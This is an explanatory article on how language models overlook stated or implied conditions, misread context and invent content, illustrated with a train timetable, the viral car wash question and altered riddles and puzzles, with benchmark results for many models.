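# Factual coherence failures in language model reasoning: overlooked conditions, misread context and invented content

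## What it means for reasoning to stay factually coherent

A language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly computing how probable each possible next word or word fragment is and adding one of them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people ask them to summarise documents, look up facts and work through problems with many steps. An answer can fail through bad arithmetic or bad logic. It can also leave out a condition in the question, take a figure from the wrong line of a document, or include a detail that has no source. Reasoning is factually coherent when the question, the supplied text or the world supports every factual claim in it, and when it leaves out no fact that bears on the answer.

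### Where a model's facts come from

The facts in a model's answer come from two sources, its training and its context. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers train a model in stages. During pretraining, they run enormous amounts of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it) whenever its predictions are wrong. The pretrained model continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks. In post-training, developers train it further on chosen examples and reward the outputs they want. In mathematics and programming, the reward can depend on whether the result is correct.

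A model's learned knowledge is what it can state from its parameters alone. Its context is all the text it is given when it answers: instructions, question, documents and earlier conversation. A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between the two, as when a document gives a museum's new closing time and the training data contained the old one.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares a reasoning model with a model that writes no trace, using a riddle about something that is dark as night in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without a trace answered "sugar cube" and explained that the cube, though white, looks dark in coffee. The reasoning model tried a pencil, a coffee bean and a candle against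 the clues and settled on the coffee bean. The first answer mentions every clue, but it distorts the one about darkness to make the sugar cube fit.

### Three failures on one timetable

Suppose the context contains this timetable, and a traveller writes that today is Sunday and asks for the first train to the city after 14:00.

| To the city | From the city |
|---|---|
| 14:20 (not on Sundays) | 14:35 |
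| 15:05 | 15:25 |
| 16:10 | 16:40 |

The right answer is 15:05. A model that answers 14:20 may have overlooked a condition. "Today is Sunday" is a stated condition, a requirement or fact that the question gives explicitly. Other conditions are implied by the goal of the question and by common knowledge. If the traveller had written at 15:00 from a café ten minutes' walk from the station, the 15:05 would be useless, although nothing in the question explicitly rules it out.

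A model that answers 14:35 has probably misread the context. The timetable lists that time, but for a train going the other way. For this question the right-hand column is a distractor, text that looks relevant to the answer but isn't. A model that answers 14:45 has invented content, since no line of the timetable gives that time.

The three kinds of failure differ in what happened to the fact. A model that overlooks a condition leaves it out of the answer entirely, while a model that misreads a condition uses it but gets its content wrong. When a model invents a claim, there was no fact to overlook or misread.

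Researchers who classify errors, whether by hand or by machine, have arrived at similar categories. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) has separate classes for ignoring conditions in the problem statement, misinterpreting them, and adding conditions that are not there. All three were frequent, while gaps in mathematical knowledge were rare. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026), a study of problems that redefine familiar symbols, also separates ignored constraints, misread tasks and added assumptions. It has another class for answers that use a symbol's usual meaning even though the problem has redefined it.

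"Factual coherence" is not a standard term. The closest formal concept is "coherent factuality", which *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) defines for reasoning in steps. The paper splits an output into an ordered list of claims *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ. The output is coherently factual if every claim *y*ᵢ is deducible from the earlier claims *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁, the question *X* and a ground truth *C*, which is a set of claims that can be accepted without argument. What belongs in *C* depends on the task. For example, if the task is to prove that √2 is irrational, *C* cannot include that fact. The paper leaves "deducible" undefined because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild.

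This definition requires claims to be supported, but not to be relevant to the question. For someone travelling on a Sunday, a reply that the first weekday train after 14:00 leaves at 14:20 would pass because it follows from the timetable, even though it doesn't help them. Rubin-Toles and colleagues accept this gap because the models they studied consistently attempted a relevant response. Factual coherence rules out such a reply by requiring the reasoning to apply the Sunday condition all the way to the answer.

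### What counts as a hallucination

Most research on these failures uses the term hallucination, but researchers disagree on what it covers. The older usage comes from work on systems that rewrite a given text, such as translators and summarisers. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines hallucination as output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, and divides it into two types. Intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary puts it in 2021. Extrinsic hallucination is content that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and it may be true. The survey also distinguishes faithfulness, which is agreement with the supplied text, from factuality, which is agreement with the world.

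The word "hallucination" took on a broader meaning when chatbots began to answer questions without any source text. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides hallucinations into two main types, failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness. A claim that the Eiffel Tower caused the extinction of a "Parisian tiger" is a factuality failure. Faithfulness failures are departures from the user's instruction, departures from the context, and self-contradictions, so even a slip in solving 2*x* + 3 = 11 counts as a hallucination. All three wrong trains are hallucinations under this scheme.

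Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object that this mixes two problems with different remedies. They measure hallucination only against the model's training data and context, and treat factuality separately. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked at the end of 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers "Tokyo". The answer is wrong, but they would not call it a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. If a model is instead given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asked where they took place according to the document, the true answer, "Paris", is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

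The objection matters when choosing a remedy. A model that abstains, by declining to answer or saying it does not know, avoids hallucinating but gains no knowledge, whereas new documents can supply facts that were missing from its training data. The definition is also hard to apply, because outsiders can seldom inspect the training data of a commercial model. Bang and colleagues work around this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have seen, and by asking about things that do not exist.

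Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace disputes over what counts as a hallucination to unstated choices. For example, suppose a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but one who studies general question answering would not. They propose that every test state its reference world (what is true), what part of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those rules.

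The invented 14:45 train shows why the declaration matters. If the timetable is complete, the claim is false and everyone may call it a hallucination. If the timetable lists only some trains, the claim is unverifiable. Ji and colleagues would then call it an extrinsic hallucination, while Liu and colleagues would class it as "unknown" and not as a hallucination. The train might even exist, in which case the answer is factual but unfaithful to the timetable.

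The wide usage is common. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) groups inserted assumptions, reasoning about a narrower problem, and omitted constraints as "hallucination errors", so all three failures share one label. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides hallucinations into eleven types, including information omission, contradiction of the input and fabricated entities. A developer could not tell from a count of hallucinations under either scheme whether the model loses conditions or makes things up. The narrow sense is more useful for that purpose. It limits hallucination to content that a model presents as fact and that neither its context nor the world supports. Overlooking a condition is then a failure of factual coherence but not a hallucination.

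In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) define a reasoning failure as any response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, contextual relevance or factual correctness. They group failures by how widely they occur. Fundamental failures stem from how models work and appear across many tasks, while other limitations are confined to a particular domain. In robustness failures, performance looks adequate but drops when the question changes slightly.

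### Persistent errors and random ones

Robustness matters because a model can give the same wrong answer every time or arrive at it by chance. If ten rewordings of the timetable question all yield 14:45, the error is persistent. If the answers vary between 14:45, 14:50 and 15:15, the model is in effect guessing.

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured how consistently a model answers a multiple-choice question when the prompt changes but the question doesn't, for instance when the options are shuffled. They define self-consistency as the probability that two randomly drawn versions of the prompt lead to the same choice. At 0.8 or above, they treat the answer as independent of the prompt. Below that, they class it as randomness, even when the standard prompt produced the right answer.

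The tests covered 16 open models from 2024 and earlier, so the figures are dated, but the pattern is still useful. On a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat scored about 35% whatever the order of the options, with a standard deviation of under half a point. This stable score hid the fact that its choice changed with the order on about 60% of the questions. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, most errors were persistent. Repeated questioning can expose a guess, but an error that is identical each time looks like knowledge, and catching it takes an outside source.

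Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the same kind of data to ask instead whether any rewording, instruction or sampling setting brings out the correct answer. If one does, they call the error a semantic illusion, after the way people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. If none does, and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call it a confabulation. The labels stopped changing after about ten paraphrases, but a confabulation label remains provisional because another paraphrase might still bring out the correct answer. The confabulation count is therefore an upper limit on the number of errors where the model cannot retrieve the answer.

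The two tests classify errors differently. If a model gives a different wrong time for every wording, the error is random under Ganesh and colleagues' test and a confabulation under Kim and colleagues'. If the model answers 14:45 for 29 wordings and 15:05 for the thirtieth, the error is persistent under Ganesh and colleagues' test and a semantic illusion under Kim and colleagues'. The terminology adds to the confusion, because Ganesh and colleagues report that some writers call random, plausible guesses "confabulation".

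Kim and colleagues also argue that only a confident error is a hallucination, not an "I don't know". They surveyed 24 researchers who had first-authored hallucination papers. Of these, 23 agreed that the two should be kept separate, and 4 said their own work had done so. Later tests separate them by reporting a guess rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines to answer.

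### Finding out which failure occurred

The final answer often doesn't show which kind of failure caused an error. In the train example, the trace behind the wrong answer of 14:20 may go straight from "after 14:00" to "14:20" without mentioning the day, which points to an overlooked condition. It may contain the line "the note means that this train runs on Sundays", which misreads the note. Or it may state that today is a public holiday with a weekday service, which nobody told the model. A correct answer can also hide a failure. For example, a model might reach 15:05 by inventing the claim that the 14:20 is sold out.

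A reasoning trace is evidence of why a model gave a false answer, but not proof, because a false step in the trace may be unrelated to the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of how the steps in such traces depend on one another, tracked what happened after erroneous steps. Some led to no conclusion, some preceded a correct answer, and only some contributed to a wrong one. In the models it covers, errors in single steps seldom affected the final answer.

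Changing the prompt gives a second line of evidence. If 14:35 disappears from the answers when the right-hand column is deleted, it probably came from that column. A stronger test is to change 14:35 to 14:40 and see whether the answer changes to match. Asking separately which trains run on Sundays tests for an overlooked condition. If the model now leaves out the 14:20, it can read the note but failed to apply it the first time. If 14:45 still appears after all these changes, it probably didn't come from the timetable. Each comparison needs several runs, because a random error can disappear by chance.

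Nobody can do this by hand for thousands of answers, so estimates of how common each failure is rely on coarser sorting. *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from mid-2026 on 195 long logic problems in Chinese, with 922 sub-questions. Another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then assigned each wrong answer to one of nine categories. The table shows the share of each model's errors in the three largest categories.

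| Model | Problems fully correct | Rule or condition misread | Invalid cases included | Valid cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.6% | 20.1% | 27.1% | 22.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.2% | 26.2% | 11.8% | 41.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.9% | 15.4% | 13.8% | 49.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.5% | 11.9% | 16.2% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.8% | 15.0% | 18.4% | 44.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 45.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 41.4% |
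| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 44.6% | 14.0% | 16.8% | 44.0% |

Misread rules and conditions account for 12% to 26% of the errors. Another 12% to 27% are invalid cases, which a model includes when it fails to apply a constraint. This category is the closest match to an overlooked condition. For six of the seven models, the most common error is ruling out possibilities too early. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models read rules much better than they keep track of everything the rules allow. The high share for Claude Opus 5 is based on relatively few errors, and no category separates out invented content.

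The accuracy of these percentages depends on the model that did the sorting, and different models can misread a text in the same way. To obtain reference answers, Zhang and colleagues had two AI agents from different developers independently translate each problem into formal logic, and a human expert then audited the translations. In 27% of the cases where the agents' answers agreed, both translations still needed correction.

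## Missing a condition that the question implies

Suppose someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks a chatbot whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned, but many language models recommend walking. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, trace the question to a social media post from February 2026, which gave the distance as 50 metres. All four chatbots in the post recommended walking.

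When a user asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash to wash their car, the question implies that the car has to get there too. Only driving does that, so the distance is irrelevant. It seems relevant because it would matter to someone going out for coffee. A model that recommends walking has considered how the user will get to the car wash but overlooked the need to bring the car.

### How often models miss it

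In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich gave each model the 50-metre version ten times in February 2026 and asked for a choice and a reason. Five models chose driving every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Another 33 never did, and the rest varied from run to run. GPT-5, for example, was right seven times out of ten. Some right answers came with reasons unrelated to the condition. Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose driving in four runs on the grounds that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive.

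Opper, the company that hosted Wunderlich's test, has a newer but undated poll that includes models released after the question spread. *I want to wash my car* reports that 36 of the 49 models that voted chose walking. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 pro chose driving, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose walking. Each model voted only once, so any one result could be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 chose walking, although it had correctly chosen driving all ten times in February.

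### What the preference depends on

Counting answers doesn't reveal how close a model came to the other choice. Li and colleagues measured this in seven open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. They gave each model the question, added the word "Final:" at the start of its reply, and computed how probable WALK and DRIVE were as the next word. The score is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, known as the log-odds:

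*s* = log *p*(WALK) − log *p*(DRIVE)

The two words are equally probable when *s* = 0. WALK is about nine times as probable as DRIVE when *s* = +2.2, and DRIVE is more probable when *s* is negative. The model writes nothing before the answer, so the score measures its immediate preference, which a reasoning trace might have changed.

The experiment used six wordings of each of three scenarios: a car wash 100 metres away, a petrol station 50 metres away for someone who needs fuel, and a tyre shop 80 metres away for someone with a flat tyre. Six of the seven models favoured walking in every wording of the car wash question, with average scores from +2.2 to +13.8. Across all three scenarios, those six models favoured driving in only 9 of 108 cases. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in 16 of its 18 cases.

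Li and colleagues altered either the distance or the goal to find out which part of the question mattered. They blanked out the phrase or replaced it with either a vaguer one or one that favoured the opposite choice, such as "100km away from my home" for the distance or "buy a coffee" for the goal. Every change to the distance moved the car wash scores towards driving. Changes to the goal mostly had smaller effects, in both directions. This suggests that the distance mattered more, but how much more is uncertain because the replacements are not equally strong. For example, 100 km is extreme, whereas the vaguer phrase, "not far from my home", still implies that the place is close.

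A second experiment avoided that problem by varying only the distance, in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 km. Li and colleagues compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If the implied condition decided the answer, the car wash score would stay below zero and barely change with distance. But the two curves had similar shapes in all seven models, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.97. The condition shifted the preference without deciding it, since the car wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model.

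The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the difference.

| Distance | Coffee shop | Car wash, if the condition shifts the score by −3 | Car wash, if the condition decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | +5 | +2 (walk) | −4 (drive) |
| 1 km | +2 | −1 (drive) | −4 (drive) |
| 5 km | −1 | −4 (drive) | −4 (drive) |

In the third column the model gets the 1 km question right and the 100 m question wrong, although the condition has the same weight in both. The six real models that failed followed this pattern and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 km. Another model that scored only +1 for coffee at 100 metres would answer correctly, because the same shift of −3 would bring it to −2. This is roughly what happened with GPT-OSS-120B. Its preference for walking was weak even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away, so a modest shift was enough.

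A large enough shift gives the right answer at every distance, so the distinction doesn't always matter in practice. When Li and colleagues varied how far someone would have to carry a heavy purchase home, four of six models were right in every case, though their scores still changed with the distance.

### Right answers that don't depend on the condition

A model that always recommends driving would pass the car wash test. To expose it, one can ask whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card, in which case walking is fine. Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of everyday questions on this principle. In one version of each pair an implied condition applies, and in the other a small edit removes it. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for instance, turns something too heavy to carry into something portable. They define selectivity as

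*S* = *p*_A − *p*_R

where *p*_A is how often the model chooses the cautious option (such as driving) when the condition applies, and *p*_R is how often it does so when the condition is absent. A model that always drives scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

They tested ten models in July 2026, with seven answers per question. The table lists the models from most to least selective. The last column covers the 16 pairs of the car wash type, in which an object has to be at the destination.

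| Model | Cautious when the condition applies | Cautious when it is absent | Right on car wash type when the condition applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 60% |
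| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 28% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | not reported |

All ten models applied an absent condition more often than they missed a real one. Tests usually contain only questions where the condition applies, so they make the models look better than they are. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition but ranked fourth, because it was cautious in 18% of the cases where it had no reason to be. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, whose score is somewhat inflated because their own ratings determined which questions went into the test.

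Models missed conditions most often on questions of the car wash type. Li and colleagues found the same in an earlier set of 500 prompts, where 14 models averaged 61.5% on such questions and at least 81.7% on every other type. The other types included questions about shops that don't offer the service and tools that can't do the job. On 19 scenarios written in three versions, accuracy rose from 70.0% when the wording favoured the wrong option most strongly to 84.3% when it favoured it least.

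### Making the model state the task first

If the goal has too little influence, an obvious remedy is to make the model write it down before it answers. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the 100-metre question, running each of six prompts 20 times. The test used STAR, a formula from job interview coaching for describing the situation, task, action and result, in that order. Whenever the model didn't clearly recommend driving, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked.

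| Prompt | Recommended driving | Corrected after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Role of expert adviser | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Role and user profile | 6 of 20 | 14 of 14 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 | 2 of 3 |
| Role, STAR and profile | 19 of 20 | 0 of 1 |
| All of these and background documents | 20 of 20 | none needed |

The framework raised the pass rate from 0% to 85% without adding any facts about the car. The profile added facts, including that the user was at home with the car parked in the driveway, but reached only 30% on its own. Jo argues that each word the model writes becomes part of the context for the next, so a line stating that the task is to get the car to the car wash makes "drive" the natural continuation. The answers fit this account, since the task line was about the car in all 17 successes and about the person in all three failures.

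The gain didn't carry over to a real application. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and compared the original ten-line prompt with the instructions of InterviewMate, an interview coaching product. Those instructions contain the same framework but run to more than 60 lines. The short prompt succeeded in all 20 trials and in all 100 trials of a repeat run. The long one succeeded in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

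Jo attributes the collapse to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion before it reasons. In one response outside the trials, the model first recommended walking, worked through the four steps, noticed that the car had to be there, and then recommended driving. The explanation is plausible, but Jo didn't test it by rerunning the long prompt without those instructions. The prompt also tells the model to play a job candidate, which could have contributed.

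Neither of Jo's studies included a question where walking was right, so a prompt that simply made the model favour driving would have looked just as good. Li and colleagues checked for this by using their pairs to test three prompts on four models. One prompt asked the model to think step by step, another to list the necessary conditions, and the third, which is closest to STAR, to break the goal into steps or resources. Of the twelve combinations, only the third prompt with DeepSeek R1 gave a statistically reliable improvement, raising selectivity by just 0.04. Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 slightly worse, because it applied absent conditions more often and caught hardly any more real ones.

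### Impossible tasks surrounded by numbers

The car wash question contains one misleading number, while the 1,145 questions in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) contain about six each. Every question describes a task that can't work and prompts the model to plan or calculate anyway. For example, a user might want to carry water in a slotted spoon, fill a battery-electric car with petrol, or pay with a photograph of banknotes. The model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't then produce a plan.

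Claude Opus 4.7 did best among 12 models, with 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%. The average pass rate was lower on questions that contained more numbers. Wu and colleagues call this salience bias, meaning that prominent details draw the model away from what the task requires. The scores don't show how often models fail this way in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept questions that strong models had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were among the models used for that selection.

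Many of the failing answers mentioned the problem and then complied anyway. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied in 86.2% of the cases where it detected a problem, but they exclude answers in which it detected one and refused. Including those lowers the figure to about 56%.

They then took answers of this kind from four models and asked the models about the underlying fact on its own. Every model answered more than 90% of these questions correctly. Adding an instruction to check feasibility first also raised the pass rates of both models they tried it on. However, none of their questions describes a feasible task, so it is unclear how often the instruction would make a model reject a sensible request.

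### Whether it is a trick question

Some people blame the question. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, Euny Hong writes that a wrong answer is no surprise if the user's intention is deliberately murky. This has some support, since only 71.5% of the 10,000 people Wunderlich had answer the same forced choice chose driving. Wording may also matter. When Opper asked six models whether to walk or "take my car", all six chose the car, including five that had chosen walking in the larger poll. But six models also agreed on driving in another Opper poll with the usual wording, so the difference may be partly chance.

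The car's location could be ambiguous, since someone whose car was already at the car wash could sensibly walk. Jo's user profile ruled out that possibility, and the model still failed to recommend driving in 14 of 20 trials. The question also isn't a trick in the way altered riddles are, because it states a goal and asks how to achieve it without imitating a well-known puzzle.

In IBM's article, company researcher Chris Hay also attributes the failures mostly to small models and to models with "thinking" switched off. That fits poorly with Wunderlich's results, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right every time and Kimi K2 Thinking was right twice in ten. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM researcher quoted in the article, adds that the example no longer works because models have since learned it from the web. The 36 votes for walking in Opper's poll count against this as a general claim, although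 some answers clearly did draw on published accounts. Sonar Pro cited descriptions of the car wash test in both of the six-model polls.

Another objection is that the models fail because they lack a piece of common-sense knowledge, not because they reason badly. The usual reply is that the same model can state the missing condition when asked. In Jo's first two experimental conditions, the follow-up question corrected 39 of 40 answers, but that question nearly states the missing condition itself. Wu and colleagues' retest has a different weakness, because it covered only answers in which the model had already noticed the problem.

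Better evidence comes from answers that mention the condition before anyone asks about it. In one of Wunderlich's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, and then chose walking. About a tenth of the failures in Jo's first study were similar. In these cases the model stated the relevant fact and didn't use it, which is a failure of reasoning. Answers that discuss only the distance are harder to classify. The lower car wash scores in Li and colleagues' experiment suggest that the goal had some effect even when a model preferred walking. But the car wash prompts mention a car and the coffee prompts don't, so the word "car" alone might have made "drive" more probable.

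## Overriding a stated condition because the problem looks familiar

When the wording of a question resembles a well-known problem, a model can give the well-known solution and ignore a condition that the question explicitly states. The condition may be only one word long, but it is in the text, unlike in the car wash question, where the reader has to infer it.

### A boat that drifts

A standard school problem asks how long a boat takes to return from B to A if it sails at 15 km/h in still water and took 8 hours to travel downstream from A to B with a current of 3 km/h. The boat covers 8 × (15 + 3) = 144 km downstream and returns at 15 − 3 = 12 km/h, so the return takes 12 hours.

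In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), Yan, Xu and colleagues replaced "traveling" with "drifting" in a problem about a boat. A drifting boat moves only as fast as the water, so the distance changes and so does the answer. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, answered 12 hours to both versions.

| Step | What the altered question requires | What o1 wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Trip from A to B | The boat drifts for 8 hours | The trip takes 8 hours |
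| Speed downstream | 3 km/h | 15 + 3 = 18 km/h |
| Distance | 8 × 3 = 24 km | 8 × 18 = 144 km |
| Speed upstream | 12 km/h | 12 km/h |
| Return time | 24 ÷ 12 = 2 hours | 144 ÷ 12 = 12 hours |

The trace departs from the question at the start. The thinking displayed on OpenAI's website mentions the boat's speed, the current and the 8 hours, but neither it nor the final answer mentions the drifting. All the arithmetic that follows is correct for a boat under power.

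Yan and colleagues tested 23 models on 158 such pairs in Chinese, most of them at primary-school level. Scores averaged 52 percentage points lower on the altered versions, and o1's score fell from 86% to 30%. Some altered problems have no solution. In one, two cars start 300 km apart and drive away from each other, and the solver has to work out when they will meet. On the problems with no solution, o1 was right 14% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 3%.

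### Riddles without a trick

Those models are now old, but most of the newer ones tested in *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) had the same weakness. The experiment used 30 riddles from the internet, each with a few words changed to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the only explanation needed is that Monday comes after Sunday.

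Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, and 100 adults answered six questions each. The models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the look-alikes, while people averaged 50.5% and 80.5%. The last column of the table comes from a memorisation check, in which each model received the first 40% of a riddle's words and had to continue it verbatim.

| | Genuine riddles correct | Look-alikes correct | Riddles completed almost word for word |
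|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Human participants | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

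In 90.8% of their wrong answers to look-alikes, the models used a trick that the question didn't need. Strict grading can't explain this, because Fascendini and colleagues also accepted unusual answers that worked. For example, in the question about the cowboy who leaves on Monday, they accepted the answer that his horse is called Sunday.

The look-alikes allow a fairer comparison between models and people, because the models had evidently seen many of the original riddles in training, whereas participants rarely knew them. The researchers excluded only 8 of the 600 human trials because the participant already knew the riddle. Models that could complete the text of more riddles also solved more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.88. But memorization hurt performance when the riddle changed. When a model's reproduction of a riddle was one standard deviation closer to the original, its odds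 of solving that riddle were 43% higher and its odds of answering the look-alike correctly were 24% lower.

Memorising a riddle doesn't make the error inevitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but got far more of the look-alikes right. Reasoning before it answered may have helped. Fascendini and colleagues state that no response used a thinking mode, but Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* lists thinking as the default for this model and offers no setting below "low". Thinking can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 47% of the look-alikes right, and developers can't switch thinking off in that model either, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*.

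Another sign of recall is a wrong answer that would have been right for the original problem. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic, shows the model examples of the new rules, and counts how often the model still gives the ordinary answer. Qwen2.5 32B adapted only partly as the number of examples grew, and weaker models kept reverting to ordinary arithmetic even with many examples.

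### Altered logic puzzles

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) define phantom recall as a confident answer that repeats a memorised solution after the puzzle has changed. They wrote 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles and tested eleven models. The models were nearly perfect on the originals. On the variations, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 54.4%. GPT-4o scored 29.5%, and Mistral 7B scored lowest at 22.1%.

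According to the paper's abstract, people do much better on the variations, but the paper reports no score for people solving them. Its human figures come from people who graded the models' answers, so *The Riddle Riddle* is the better source for comparing models with people.

Some of the variations are also questionable. In one, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of trained shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten in 3 days. In the classic riddle the lions haven't eaten for three years, so they are dead. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all chose the lions, on the false grounds that three days without food would have killed or badly weakened them. But the answer key gives the first room, apparently because its fire is in a fireplace. A different answer could also be reasonable, so the scores may be somewhat too low.

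### Failing to take in the condition, or setting it aside

A model might give the classic answer because its reasoning left out the changed condition, or because it considered the condition and then rejected it. Another puzzle from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues produced answers of both kinds. Three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and in the classic version each picks a direction at random. Two of the eight possible combinations avoid a head-on collision, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the variation, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so the probability is 0.

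GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4. Two of the answers gave each ant a choice of direction, although the question didn't include one. The third explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". That can't be an oversight, because the answer quotes the condition before replacing it. The other two look like oversights, as does o1's answer about the boat, but the models may have processed the condition without writing it down.

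The answers about the lions suggest a third possibility. They repeat the changed number correctly, but then reach the old conclusion by making a false claim about lions.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tried to measure how often models register a condition but still fail. Their test set, ReasoningTrap, contains 84 altered maths problems and 80 altered puzzles. In one puzzle, the task is to measure 3 gallons of water with several jugs, one of which holds exactly 3 gallons. In another, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile". A reasoning model dismissed the literal reading as trivial, changed the phrase to "temporarily infertile" and calculated the population's growth as in the classic Fibonacci puzzle.

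For each response, GPT-4o-mini read the first 15 paragraphs and judged whether they reflected the question's conditions. Jang and colleagues then calculated accuracy among those responses alone:

accuracy after noticing = (condition noticed and answer right) ÷ (condition noticed)

A low value means the model often notices the condition and still gets the answer wrong. For Qwen3-32B on the puzzles, the value was 74% without a reasoning trace and 38% with one. The next table gives the overall accuracy on the puzzles and the share of responses that passed the noticing check. Each row compares the same model with and without thinking mode, except for DeepSeek, where V3 and R1 are separate models.

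| Model | Correct without a trace | Correct with a trace | Noticed without a trace | Noticed with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 89.3% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 84.2% | 96.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 86.2% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 54.0% | 50.6% | 80.0% | 97.3% |

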